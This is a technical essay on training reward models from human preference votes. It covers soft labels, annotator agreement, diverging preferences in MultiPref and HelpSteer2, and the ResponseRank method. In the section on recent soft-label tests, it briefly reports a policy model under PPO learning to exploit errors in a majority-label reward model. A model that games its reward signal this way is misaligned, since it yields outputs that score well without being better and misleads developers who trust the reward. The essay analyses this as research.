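Work on reward models often relies on a weaker assumption. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption, often made unconsciously, that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. If so, a vote share estimates how the population would vote, but it doesn't show how strongly anyone feels unless everyone also has the same preference gap.

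### What four votes can show

Developers usually have few votes on each pair of responses. MultiPref, for example, has 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, four people from a pool of 227 annotators judged each pair, two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field. Annotators could call a tie, and did so in about 26% of judgments.

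If no annotator marks a tie, four votes can split only three ways. An even split gives a gap of 0, a three-to-one vote gives 1.10, and a unanimous vote gives log(4/0), which is infinite. The standard error for the three-to-one vote is 1/√(4 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 1.15. A rough 95% interval for that gap runs from −1.2 to 3.4, which includes a clear preference for the response that lost the vote.

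The table shows how often four independent votes would split each way.

| True gap | Unanimous | Three to one | Two to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 29.1% | 47.7% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 33.2% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 16.4% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.03% |

A unanimous vote is good evidence that annotators aren't indifferent, but it barely distinguishes a gap of 3 from a gap of 5. Statisticians often avoid infinite estimates by adding half a vote to each side, which gives 2.20 for a four-to-none vote. But the same rule gives 3.04 for ten to none, so the estimate depends heavily on how many people the developer asked.

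Small groups also make agreement look higher than it is. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the majority's average share of the vote in HelpSteer2 is 74%, with about 3.5 annotators per pair. Annotators choosing at random would produce a similar figure, averaging 75% in groups of three and 69% in groups of four. The paper's figure for MultiPref is only 63%, which is lower than random choices would give and probably reflects the paper's method of counting ties.

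### More votes or more pairs

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people choose the correct response when the other contains a factual error, and she can pay for 1,000 judgments. She could label 1,000 pairs once each or 250 pairs four times each. Labeling 1,000 pairs gives a more precise estimate because some errors are easier to notice than others. The two plans would be equally precise if people chose correctly at the same rate in every pair. If the rate averages 75% across pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the estimated average is 1.4 points with 1,000 pairs and 1.8 points with 250. The second plan would need about 1,640 judgments to match the first.

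A reward model learns from features that many pairs share, so this reasoning favors labeling more pairs over collecting more votes on each. A result by Halpern and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They measure a model by the squared difference between its predicted vote shares and the true ones. Replacing a pair's true share p with the share from n votes adds p(1−p)/n to this error on average. At a true share of 75%, that is 0.19 for one vote and 0.05 for four. The added error is the same for every model, so with enough pairs, even one vote per pair is sufficient to identify the model that best predicts vote shares.

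Repeated votes also show which pairs people disagree about, and they let a majority outvote a mistake. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes an earlier dataset in which annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three votes raised agreement only to 77% and required three times as many votes. Independent errors would produce about the same gain. If each annotator had an 83% chance of being right on every pair, two annotators would agree 72% of the time, and one would agree with the majority of three others 78% of the time.

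Three to five annotators may also be too few to show what a crowd thinks, as *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) suggests. The paper tested classifiers on subjective language tasks outside RLHF. Training on vote shares from a few annotators made predictions slightly better calibrated, but the models were generally no less confident on items that had divided people.

All of this evidence is indirect, because none of these studies compares a reward model trained on many pairs labeled once with one trained on fewer pairs labeled several times, using the same total number of judgments. Developers need that comparison. Until someone runs it, a sensible compromise is to label most pairs once and a random sample several times. The sample would show how much people disagree, and about what, without multiplying the cost of the whole dataset.

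### Using votes in training

A developer with several votes per pair can use the share q of votes that went to A as a soft label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -q\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-q)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A).$$

For a three-to-one vote, this loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10. It equals, up to a constant factor, the loss from entering the four votes as separate training examples. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels where experts keep disagreeing because the question itself is ambiguous. In those cases, the spread of answers is a better target than any one person's vote.

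Soft labels also work with DPO. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) averages the votes on each pair and uses that average to make DPO less sensitive to errors in the preference data. When a pair has only one binary label, the method reduces to ordinary DPO, so it helps only when there is more than one vote or a model's estimate of the vote.

Alternatively, weighting keeps the majority's choice as the label but gives contested pairs less influence. For example, a developer could multiply the ordinary loss by 1 for a unanimous vote and by 0.5 for a three-to-one vote. The table compares how strongly each method pushes the gap on a three-to-one pair toward the majority's choice.

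| Current gap | Majority label | Majority label, weight 0.5 | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.20 |

Weighting and soft labels start out the same. With a soft label, the reward gap stops growing at 1.10, and training shrinks it if it gets larger. Weighting only slows the gap's growth and sets no value at which it stops.

Filtering out contested pairs makes the gaps in the remaining pairs look larger. Suppose the true gap is 1.10, so each of four annotators chooses A 75% of the time. All four choose A in 31.6% of such pairs and B in 0.4%. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, A wins 81 times as often as B, and the log-odds rise to 4.39, four times the true gap. Every gap is multiplied by four when every pair has four votes, so a single adjustment to β can undo the effect. It can't when some pairs have three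 votes and others five, because the multiplier then differs between pairs.

Replacing votes with a majority label distorts the gaps less, but it still stretches larger gaps by a larger factor. With three voters, a gap of 1.10 becomes 1.69 and a gap of 2.94 becomes 4.92.

### An early test with summaries

Gooding and Mansoor tested whether a reward model learns more from pairs that people agree about. They used 64,832 human judgments that Stiennon and colleagues had collected on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and kept only pairs with more than one annotator. Agreement ranged from a pair of summaries of a question about a road trip, over which 22 people split evenly, to a pair for which all 22 preferred the same summary.

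The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One contained the pairs with the highest annotator agreement, one the pairs with the lowest, one a balanced range of agreement levels, and one a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs. The balanced set gave the highest accuracy. The model trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the worst and improved most slowly.

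They also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
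| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Finally, they used each reward model to train a small summarizer and scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. The balanced set led to the highest scores before overfitting began, and the low-agreement set led to the lowest. The high-agreement set produced no improvement on two of the three versions of ROUGE, although its reward model had done well in the other tests. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that reward models learn superficial signs of quality from pairs with an obvious winner.

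Their conclusion that a range of agreement works best fits the theory, since pairs with moderate gaps contain the most information about the sizes of preferences. But the experiment gives little reason to select pairs by agreement. The random sample had the highest average correlation with the experts (0.63, against 0.57 for both the balanced and high-agreement sets), and the researchers acknowledge that its mix of agreement levels was close to that of the balanced set.

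Low-agreement pairs gave poor results because the reward models were trained on binary comparisons. When 22 people split evenly, the choice of winner is arbitrary. A soft label of 50% would have recorded that the two summaries were about equally good. The study therefore shows that forcing a winner onto contested pairs does harm, but it doesn't test whether the vote shares themselves help.

### Recent tests of soft labels

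Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the same pairs with either soft labels or majority labels. The table shows their results on RewardBench for the datasets with human votes. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

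| Dataset and model size | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, majority | Brier, soft | Brier, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.203 | 0.244 |
| HelpSteer2, 1 billion | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| HelpSteer3, 1 billion | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |

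Soft labels improved the Brier score in four of the five comparisons and accuracy in three. On a second benchmark, based on human preferences, the accuracies differed by at most one percentage point. The most consistent effect was that soft labels made the models less overconfident.

Fang and colleagues dropped every pair with an evenly split vote, so the soft labels left out the clearest evidence of a small gap between responses. Both benchmarks also record only which response won, so the results don't show whether the model learned a smaller gap for a pair with a three-to-one vote than for one with a unanimous vote.

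Fang and colleagues then used reward models trained on MultiPref to train a 1-billion-parameter language model with PPO, and scored the results with a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model. The soft-label and majority-label reward models performed about equally well when used only to pick the best of several responses. During PPO, however, the language model trained on the majority-label rewards soon got worse because it learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

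We'd expect that pattern if soft labels mainly change the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which matter in PPO but not for picking the higher-scoring response. But a reward model trained on majority labels also has larger gaps overall, and Fang and colleagues list only one setting for β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β, so the majority-label run may have failed just because it moved too far. A fair comparison would first put both sets of rewards on the same scale.

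### When people want different things

A vote share can be badly misleading if annotators disagree about what makes a response good. Suppose 60% of people have a utility gap of +3 in favor of A and 40% have a gap of −3. Those in the first group choose A 95.3% of the time and those in the second 4.7%, so A's share is

0.6 × 95.3% + 0.4 × 4.7% = 59.1%.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A with a reward gap of +3, and the other 40% prefer response B with a gap of −3. If each annotator votes according to Bradley–Terry, A gets about 59% of the votes. Fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to that share gives a gap of 0.37, which looks like near-indifference although everyone feels strongly. The average gap is 0.6. If both groups felt twice as strongly, with gaps of +6 and −6, A's share would rise only to about 60%. In a population like this, the vote mostly measures the relative sizes of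 the groups.

Collecting votes from more people on the same pair wouldn't distinguish the divided population from one in which everyone has a gap of 0.37, because both would produce the same 59.1%. Asking the same people again would distinguish them, because a person would repeat her choice 91% of the time in the divided population and 52% of the time in the nearly indifferent one. Two different people would agree 52% of the time in both. If people usually repeat their own choices but often disagree with each other, that is therefore a sign of conflicting values, and a developer could check for it by asking the same people a few hundred of the questions twice.

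Halpern and colleagues train a set of reward models so that the weighted share of models favoring A matches the share of annotators who do. Each new model learns from the errors that remain after the earlier ones. They don't try to recover the mixture of preferences behind the vote shares, which a developer can't do without knowing who cast each vote. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to predict held-out vote shares better than any single model that always sides entirely with the majority.

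The comparison favors the set of models, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 75% for the majority rather than 100%. The method also isn't designed to measure strength of preference. Two models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would describe the two groups in the divided population well, but the calibration rule uses only the order in which each model ranks the responses, so a gap in reward of 3 would satisfy it as well as a gap of 0.03.

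### Why annotators disagree

How much this matters depends on whether real disagreements come from conflicting preferences or from mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in MultiPref and in the individual HelpSteer2 annotations, including pairs that the public release had left out because annotators disagreed too much. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless everyone had only a slight preference or none. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, so an even vote on those pairs can't mean that all the annotators were indifferent.

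The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to develop a list of ten causes, and a pair could have more than one.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
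| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref prompt was about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses were 356 and 53 words long. People could reasonably have strong, opposite preferences between them, depending on whether they want advice or a quick answer.

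Unclear prompts cause a different kind of split. In one HelpSteer2 prompt, the user asked the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database. In one response, the assistant described itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it printed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators who read the request differently may share the same values and still strongly prefer opposite responses. A clearer prompt might remove this disagreement, but the disagreement about the necklace would persist unless the prompt specified a length.

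Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error, and that over 75% are influenced by factors such as complexity, length or an unclear prompt. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they inferred the causes by reading the responses and didn't ask the annotators. When three of the researchers labeled the same 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the full set of causes was moderate (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

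The study also lacks a comparison group of pairs on which annotators agreed. Chatbot responses often differ in length and format, even when everyone prefers the same one. If 40% of unanimous pairs also differed noticeably in length, finding such differences in 38% of contested pairs would tell us little about why annotators disagreed. Still, the strong preferences on both sides are hard to explain as random errors by people who value the two responses almost equally.

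### Predicting disagreement

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models mostly don't give smaller gaps to pairs that divide people. A regression model trained on HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness ratings gave an average gap of 1.57 to pairs with high agreement, 0.86 to pairs that most annotators called a tie, and 1.34 to pairs with strong preferences on both sides.

Training a Bradley–Terry model on every vote, which is equivalent to using soft labels, made it less confident overall. On MultiPref, its average confidence in the response it favored fell from 79% to 67% on pairs with high agreement, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The log-odds fell by about half in both cases, so a developer could get much the same result by doubling β.

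The alternative they propose is to predict two numbers for each response, the average reward μ that people would give it and the standard deviation σ of those rewards. The difference between two responses then follows a normal distribution, and fixed cutoffs turn it into the grades that annotators can give:

- A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie.
- A difference from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference.
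- A difference of 1.5 or more is a significant preference.

Suppose the average reward difference is 0.6 in favor of A. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 41% of people will call a tie, 54% will slightly prefer A and 4% will significantly prefer it. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts that 38% will significantly prefer A and 24% will significantly prefer B. Training fits these predictions to the annotators' grades. The method also assumes that people's rewards for the two responses are more closely correlated when more annotators call the pair a tie.

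The researchers compared methods by measuring how often each one rated a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Random guessing would score 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as the sign of disagreement.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
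|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, without grades | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, with grades | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier for ratings of 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The proposed model was as accurate as Bradley–Terry and better at finding divisive pairs, but its detection score of 0.615 is still low. A developer who used it to remove divisive pairs would also remove many that people agreed on. The Bradley–Terry results further weaken the case for soft labels. A model that learned small reward gaps for contested pairs would have a detection score well above 0.5, but even the version trained on all the votes scored slightly below 0.5.

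Grades probably help because choices alone can't distinguish a large average gap with a lot of noise from a small one with little noise. Doubling both the average gap and the spread would leave the share of annotators choosing each response unchanged, but with fixed cutoffs between grades, it would move more judgments into the "significant" category.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding a rough quality label (low, middle or high) for each response, taken from an existing reward model or a language model used as a judge. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on MultiPref scored up to 83.1% on RewardBench, compared with 72.6% for soft-label Bradley–Terry and 78.3% for the same mean-and-spread model without the quality labels. However, the existing reward model that supplied some of these labels scores 93.1% on that benchmark, so some of the improvement could come from copying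 a better model. The paper also doesn't test a plain Bradley–Terry model with the same extra labels.

### Agreement without strong preferences

Instructions and procedures can raise agreement without changing how anyone feels about the responses. In *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024), three annotators compared pairs of creative texts. For some pairs they gave only an overall preference, and for others they first scored five qualities, such as readability and logic. They agreed more often on the overall preference when they scored the qualities first. Combining votes from the two procedures would make preferences look stronger for the pairs scored this way. HelpSteer2 has a rule that the shorter of two equally good answers should win. Such a rule can produce unanimous votes even from people with no preference of their own.

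Votes also contain less information when people make the same mistakes. If four annotators' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their votes contain about as much information as two independent votes (4/(1 + 3 × 0.3) = 2.1). For example, all four may choose a well-written medical answer because none of them noticed that it gives the wrong dose. Showing everyone the responses in the same order can also lead them to make the same mistakes, if people tend to favor whichever response they read first.

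Once annotators discuss a comparison, their labels are no longer independent. Gooding and Mansoor report that the researchers who built the summary dataset agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% after discussing them. Some may have noticed errors they had missed, and others may have deferred to a colleague. Either way, 95% agreement doesn't imply a utility gap of 2.94.

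MultiPref uses two experts and two crowdworkers per comparison, and the experts may notice technical errors that the crowdworkers miss. If two-to-two votes were random, the two experts would vote together against the two crowdworkers in a third of them. A developer can check the actual proportion because the dataset records who the experts were. A much higher proportion would suggest that many of these ties reflect differences in knowledge rather than weak preferences.

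Even independent annotators with the same values can agree unanimously about something trivial. Four out of four could reject one response for a typo and another for dangerous medical advice, and adding more annotators, however many, would not show which error matters more to the person who relies on the answer.

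## Ranking comparisons by strength: a test of the signals side by side

If an annotator took 5 seconds over one pair of responses and 20 over another, the times suggest that the first preference was stronger, though they may not show by how much. ResponseRank, a method that Kaufmann and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, trains a reward model on such rankings of preference strength. It works with any strength proxy, so they could test response time, stated strength and annotator agreement on the same dataset. Agreement beat ordinary Bradley–Terry training, stated strength roughly matched it, and response time did no better than random numbers.

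### From a proxy to a ranking

ResponseRank trains a reward model in five steps:

1. Divide the comparisons into strata within which the proxy should mean the same thing, such as all the comparisons by one annotator.
2. Write each comparison with the chosen response first, and sort each stratum from the strongest preference to the weakest. If the proxy is response time, the fastest comparison goes first.
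3. Split any stratum that contains ties, so that no ranking has two comparisons with the same proxy value. The developer can also choose shorter rankings if the proxy is noisy.
4. Add an artificial item with a fixed score of zero, called the anchor, to the bottom of each ranking.
5. Train the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible. The score of a comparison is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one.

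The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. It builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly picking one of the remaining items, each with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. For items with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, listed in ranked order, the probability of the ranking is

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j}+e^{s_{j+1}}+\cdots+e^{s_n}}.$$

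Suppose an annotator makes four comparisons in 1.2, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.3 seconds, and the reward model currently gives them score differences of 1.7, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. With the anchor at 0, the calculation is:

| Pick | Score of the right item | Its weight | Total weight of the remaining items | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.7 | 5.47 | 13.30 | 0.412 |
| Second | 1.0 | 2.72 | 7.83 | 0.347 |
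| Third | 0.9 | 2.46 | 5.11 | 0.481 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.65 | 0.622 |

The anchor is then the only item left, so the last factor is 1. The product is about 0.043, and the loss is −log 0.043, or 3.15.

If the reward model had the same four score differences in the opposite order, with 0.5 for the fastest comparison and 1.7 for the slowest, the probability would fall to 0.0065. Bradley–Terry would give the four labels a probability of 0.27 either way, because that probability doesn't depend on which comparison has which difference.

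If a stratum has only one comparison, the ranking contains just that comparison and the anchor. The ranking's probability is $e^s/(e^s+1)$, which equals σ(s), so the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss. A developer can therefore mix comparisons that have a proxy value with ones that don't by putting each comparison without one in its own stratum.

### What the ranking does to the gaps

Ranking comparisons by strength can show which of two responses someone prefers even if they never compared the two directly. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, they must prefer B to C. Strength information can therefore make a reward model more accurate about which response is better, as well as by how much.

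It can also connect comparisons from different prompts. An annotator's ranking might place a medical comparison above one about party invitations, and Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that ordinal labels lack this information. Strata limit these connections because the method never compares proxy values across strata.

The ranking loss also changes how much each label counts. Suppose an untrained reward model gives every response the same score. Bradley–Terry training would push all four gaps in the example toward the chosen response by 0.5. The ranking loss pushes the strongest by 0.80, the second by 0.55, the third by 0.22 and the weakest by −0.28. Because the last value is negative, training at first favors the response the annotator rejected in the weakest comparison. Once the stronger gaps have grown, the push on the weakest becomes the same as in Bradley–Terry training.

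ResponseRank can therefore help without measuring preference strength well. If the labels at the bottom of a ranking are often mistakes, giving them less influence will improve the reward model, much as weighting by stated strength does. The same mechanism does harm when the proxy wrongly puts a correct label at the bottom, because that label is then pushed the wrong way. In rankings of two comparisons, the initial pushes are 0.67 and 0.17, both positive, so neither label is initially pushed the wrong way. This fits Kaufmann and colleagues' finding that short rankings are much more robust to noise than long ones.

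The method is presented as making minimal assumptions, since the proxy only has to rise or fall with preference strength inside each stratum. That is enough to learn which of two gaps is larger, but the loss also makes an assumption about how much larger. Under Plackett–Luce, a gap of 3 should rank above a gap of 2 in σ(1), or 73%, of cases. If a very clean proxy orders them correctly 95% of the time, the ranking loss is lowest when the two gaps differ by 2.94 instead of 1, and if a noisy proxy is right 55% of the time, it is lowest at a difference of 0.20.

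The shared reward model limits this distortion because all the gaps must come from one set of scores. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by Suppes and Winet showing that, if the set of options is rich enough, a complete and consistent ordering of utility differences determines the utilities up to their zero point and unit. A dataset with a noisy proxy and a few comparisons in each ranking is far from meeting these conditions.

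### Measuring whether the gaps are right

Accuracy can't show whether a reward model has learned the sizes of preferences, so Kaufmann and colleagues introduced the Pearson distance correlation (PDC). It takes random pairs of items, computes the true utility gap and the predicted one for each pair, drops the signs, and correlates the two:

$$\text{PDC} = \mathrm{Corr}\big(|u(X)-u(X')|,\; |\hat u(X)-\hat u(X')|\big).$$

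Here u is the true utility and $\hat u$ is the learned reward. A PDC of 1 means the predicted gaps rise exactly linearly with the true ones, and 0 means they are uncorrelated. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the PDC, which is sensible because β can absorb the constant.

Suppose three responses have utilities of 0, 1 and 4, so the gaps are 1, 3 and 4. A model that scores them 0, 2 and 8 has a PDC of 1. A model that scores them 0, 1 and 2 has the right order but the wrong spacing, and its PDC is 0.76. A model that scores them 0, −1 and −4 also has a PDC of 1, though it reverses every preference. Kaufmann and colleagues intend PDC to ignore direction, and recommend using it alongside accuracy.

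PDC is less independent of ranking accuracy than the paper suggests. The paper argues that a model could predict every preference correctly and still have a PDC of zero, and demonstrates this by shuffling the sizes of the predicted gaps while keeping their signs. But a reward model gives each response one score, and shuffled gaps generally don't correspond to any set of scores. If a model ranks all the responses correctly, the gap between the best and the worst has to be larger than any gap between neighbors. If utilities follow a bell curve, a model that knows only each response's percentile would have a PDC of 0.94. A higher PDC can therefore come from getting more of the order right.

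PDC also requires the true utilities, which exist only in simulations. For real data, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on the whole dataset and treating its utility gaps as the truth when evaluating models trained on smaller parts. The standard would then include the Bradley–Terry model's errors. Their tests with real annotators use accuracy and benchmark scores instead.

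### Simulated annotators

In the simulations, each item was a list of 20 random numbers and a random neural network supplied its true utility. A small network then learned from 50 comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues divided these among five simulated annotators and multiplied each annotator's response times by a random factor. They repeated this 100 times for each of three kinds of data:

- choices and times without any noise
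- Bradley–Terry choices, with times drawn from a log-normal distribution around a value that falls as the gap grows
- choices and times from the drift-diffusion model

About 8% of the choices in the two noisy versions favored the worse item. The table gives the average results.

| Training method | PDC, no noise | PDC, log-normal times | PDC, drift-diffusion | Accuracy, drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
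| Bradley–Terry | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 76.3% |
| ResponseRank, one stratum per annotator | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 77.7% |
| ResponseRank, annotators pooled | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 69.9% |
| ResponseRank, shuffled times | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 67.2% |
| Regression on response times | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 71.4% |

With strata, ResponseRank was the best method on all three types of response times. It matched Bradley–Terry's final results with 61–83% of the data. The advantage was smallest with drift-diffusion times, where PDC rose by 0.06 and accuracy by 1.4 points. Drift-diffusion times are the most realistic type, although the simulation still leaves out differences in reading time, careless clicks and extra questions.

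Without strata, ResponseRank did much worse than Bradley–Terry, which ignores the times. The paper states that this pooled version stays slightly above the baseline, but its tables show it well below Bradley–Terry. Shuffling the times lowered performance further. Kaufmann and colleagues call the method robust because its PDC stayed above zero with shuffled times, but that PDC was only about half of Bradley–Terry's.

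In this simulation, the slowest of the five annotators typically took about nine times as long as the fastest for the same decision, compared with about four times in the story study described earlier. In a second set of simulations, every annotator worked at the same speed, which shows how much these differences mattered. With drift-diffusion data, the pooled version then had a PDC of 0.50, the same as Bradley–Terry, while the version with strata still reached 0.56.

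There were no speed differences to remove in that second test, so stratifying must have helped for another reason, probably that dividing 50 comparisons among five annotators produces shorter rankings, which are less affected by noise. This could explain about a quarter of the difference between the pooled and stratified versions in the first test (0.06 of 0.23), and differences in speed could explain the rest.

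The regression method assumes a single known formula linking response time to utility gap. It did slightly better than ResponseRank when the formula was correct and everyone worked at the same speed, with a PDC of 0.69 against 0.66 on the log-normal data. ResponseRank uses only the order of the times, so it loses a little information in ideal conditions but avoids a large loss when annotators differ.

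### The signals on real annotations

Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref for the test with real annotators. They removed pairs with a response longer than 1,024 tokens, which left 9,846, and set aside 2,000 for testing. For each remaining pair, they picked one of the four judgments at random as the label, as if only one person had judged it, and they dropped ties.

They then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, in several ways:

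- **Response time.** They compared times only among judgments by the same annotator on texts of similar length, in rankings of at most two.
- **Stated strength.** They paired "clear" preferences with "slight" ones by the same annotator. Because slight preferences were more common, 33% of comparisons had no partner and counted as ordinary Bradley–Terry labels.
- **Agreement.** They ranked comparisons by how far the four annotators agreed, without strata. The rankings had 4.6 comparisons on average.
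- **Random order.** They ranked pairs of comparisons at random, to show what the loss does without any information about strength.

Each method had 30 runs with different random seeds and data splits. The main test was RewardBench 2, a benchmark with prompts from outside MultiPref. On most of its questions, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score about 25%.

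| Training method | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench (original) | Held-out MultiPref pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, three epochs | 52.6 | 78.4 | 70.9% |
| Bradley–Terry, two epochs | 51.1 | 77.8 | 74.2% |
| Agreement | 55.6 | 80.0 | 75.4% (with half the training data) |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | 79.2 | 73.9% |
| Response time | 47.2 | 74.0 | 72.4% |
| Random order | 47.7 | 76.3 | 72.2% |

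An epoch is one pass through the training data. The main Bradley–Terry baseline had three, like the ResponseRank models.

Ranking by agreement scored 3.0 points higher than this baseline on RewardBench 2. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 1.7 to 4.3 points. The interval reflects random variation from training and from splitting the data, but not variation across datasets, base models or benchmarks, because all 30 runs used the same ones. Kaufmann and colleagues also used RewardBench 2 scores when choosing their training settings. They applied the same settings to every method and found that the results didn't depend heavily on them, so this choice probably affects the absolute scores more than the comparison.

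Ranking by stated strength gained 0.6 points, which isn't statistically significant (p = 0.414). Ranking by response time lost 5.4 points and random order lost 4.9, a difference well within the noise.

The results differ on the held-out MultiPref pairs, where even random order beats the three-epoch baseline. A loss that ranks comparisons at random favors similar gaps for all of them, which discourages extreme confidence about a few. Stopping Bradley–Terry training after two epochs is a simpler way to limit overfitting, and it beat random order, response time and stated strength on these pairs. With half the training data, agreement's lead shrinks to 1.2 points when measured against the two-epoch baseline.

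The two-epoch baseline was weaker on RewardBench 2, mainly in the category that tests whether a response sticks to the prompt. Agreement was the only signal that clearly beat the better of the two baselines on both tests.

Most of these scores depend only on which response the model ranks higher. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on a reward-model benchmark correlates strongly but not perfectly with calibration, or how closely predicted choice probabilities match actual frequencies. A 3-point gain on RewardBench 2 therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the reward gaps are better. One category comes closer to testing the gaps because its questions have several equally good answers, which a reward model should score about equally. Using annotator agreement improved results in that category, as well as in safety and mathematics.

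### What the agreement score contains

The score that ranked the comparisons counts each clear preference as 1, each slight preference as 0.5 and each tie as 0. It is the absolute difference between the two responses' totals, divided by four. Four clear votes for A give a score of 1. Four slight votes for A give 0.5, as do three clear votes for A and one clear vote for B.

The variant that Kaufmann and colleagues call agreement therefore also uses stated strength, from four people instead of one. The researchers tried weights of 0.25 and 0.75 for slight preferences and found little change. They don't report a test with a weight of 1, which would have left only the votes. Comparing that test with the main result would have shown how much the stated strengths contributed.

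Their Bradley–Terry baseline used one judgment per pair and the agreement variant used information from all four, so the 3-point gain could come from the extra judgments rather than from the ranking loss. The appendix contains a partial answer. Kaufmann and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry models with soft labels based on all four judgments, in two versions:

- The first set the probability of the sampled annotator's choice to 0.5 plus half the agreement score. It scored 0.5 points above the baseline on RewardBench 2 (p = 0.314).
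- The second used the average opinion of the four annotators, so the label favored whichever response the group preferred. It scored 0.4 points below the baseline (p = 0.694).

Neither difference is statistically significant. The four judgments apparently helped little as soft labels, which is evidence that the ranking loss itself matters.

But the soft labels weren't the strongest alternative. The first version has a flaw when the sampled annotator is in the minority. If three people clearly prefer A and one clearly prefers B, and the sample picks the one who prefers B, the target gives B a 75% chance of winning. (The ranking variant also trains on the minority label here.) The second version avoids this, but it converts the scores to probabilities by an arbitrary rule. Four slight preferences for A become a 75% chance of choosing A, although all four people chose it.

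A developer with four judgments per pair would more naturally train Bradley–Terry on the majority's choice, or multiply each pair's loss by its agreement score. The paper doesn't compare ResponseRank with either method. The comparison with weighting would be particularly informative because weighting also reduces the influence of doubtful labels. If weighting matched ResponseRank, the gain would probably come from cleaner labels instead of better estimates of strength.

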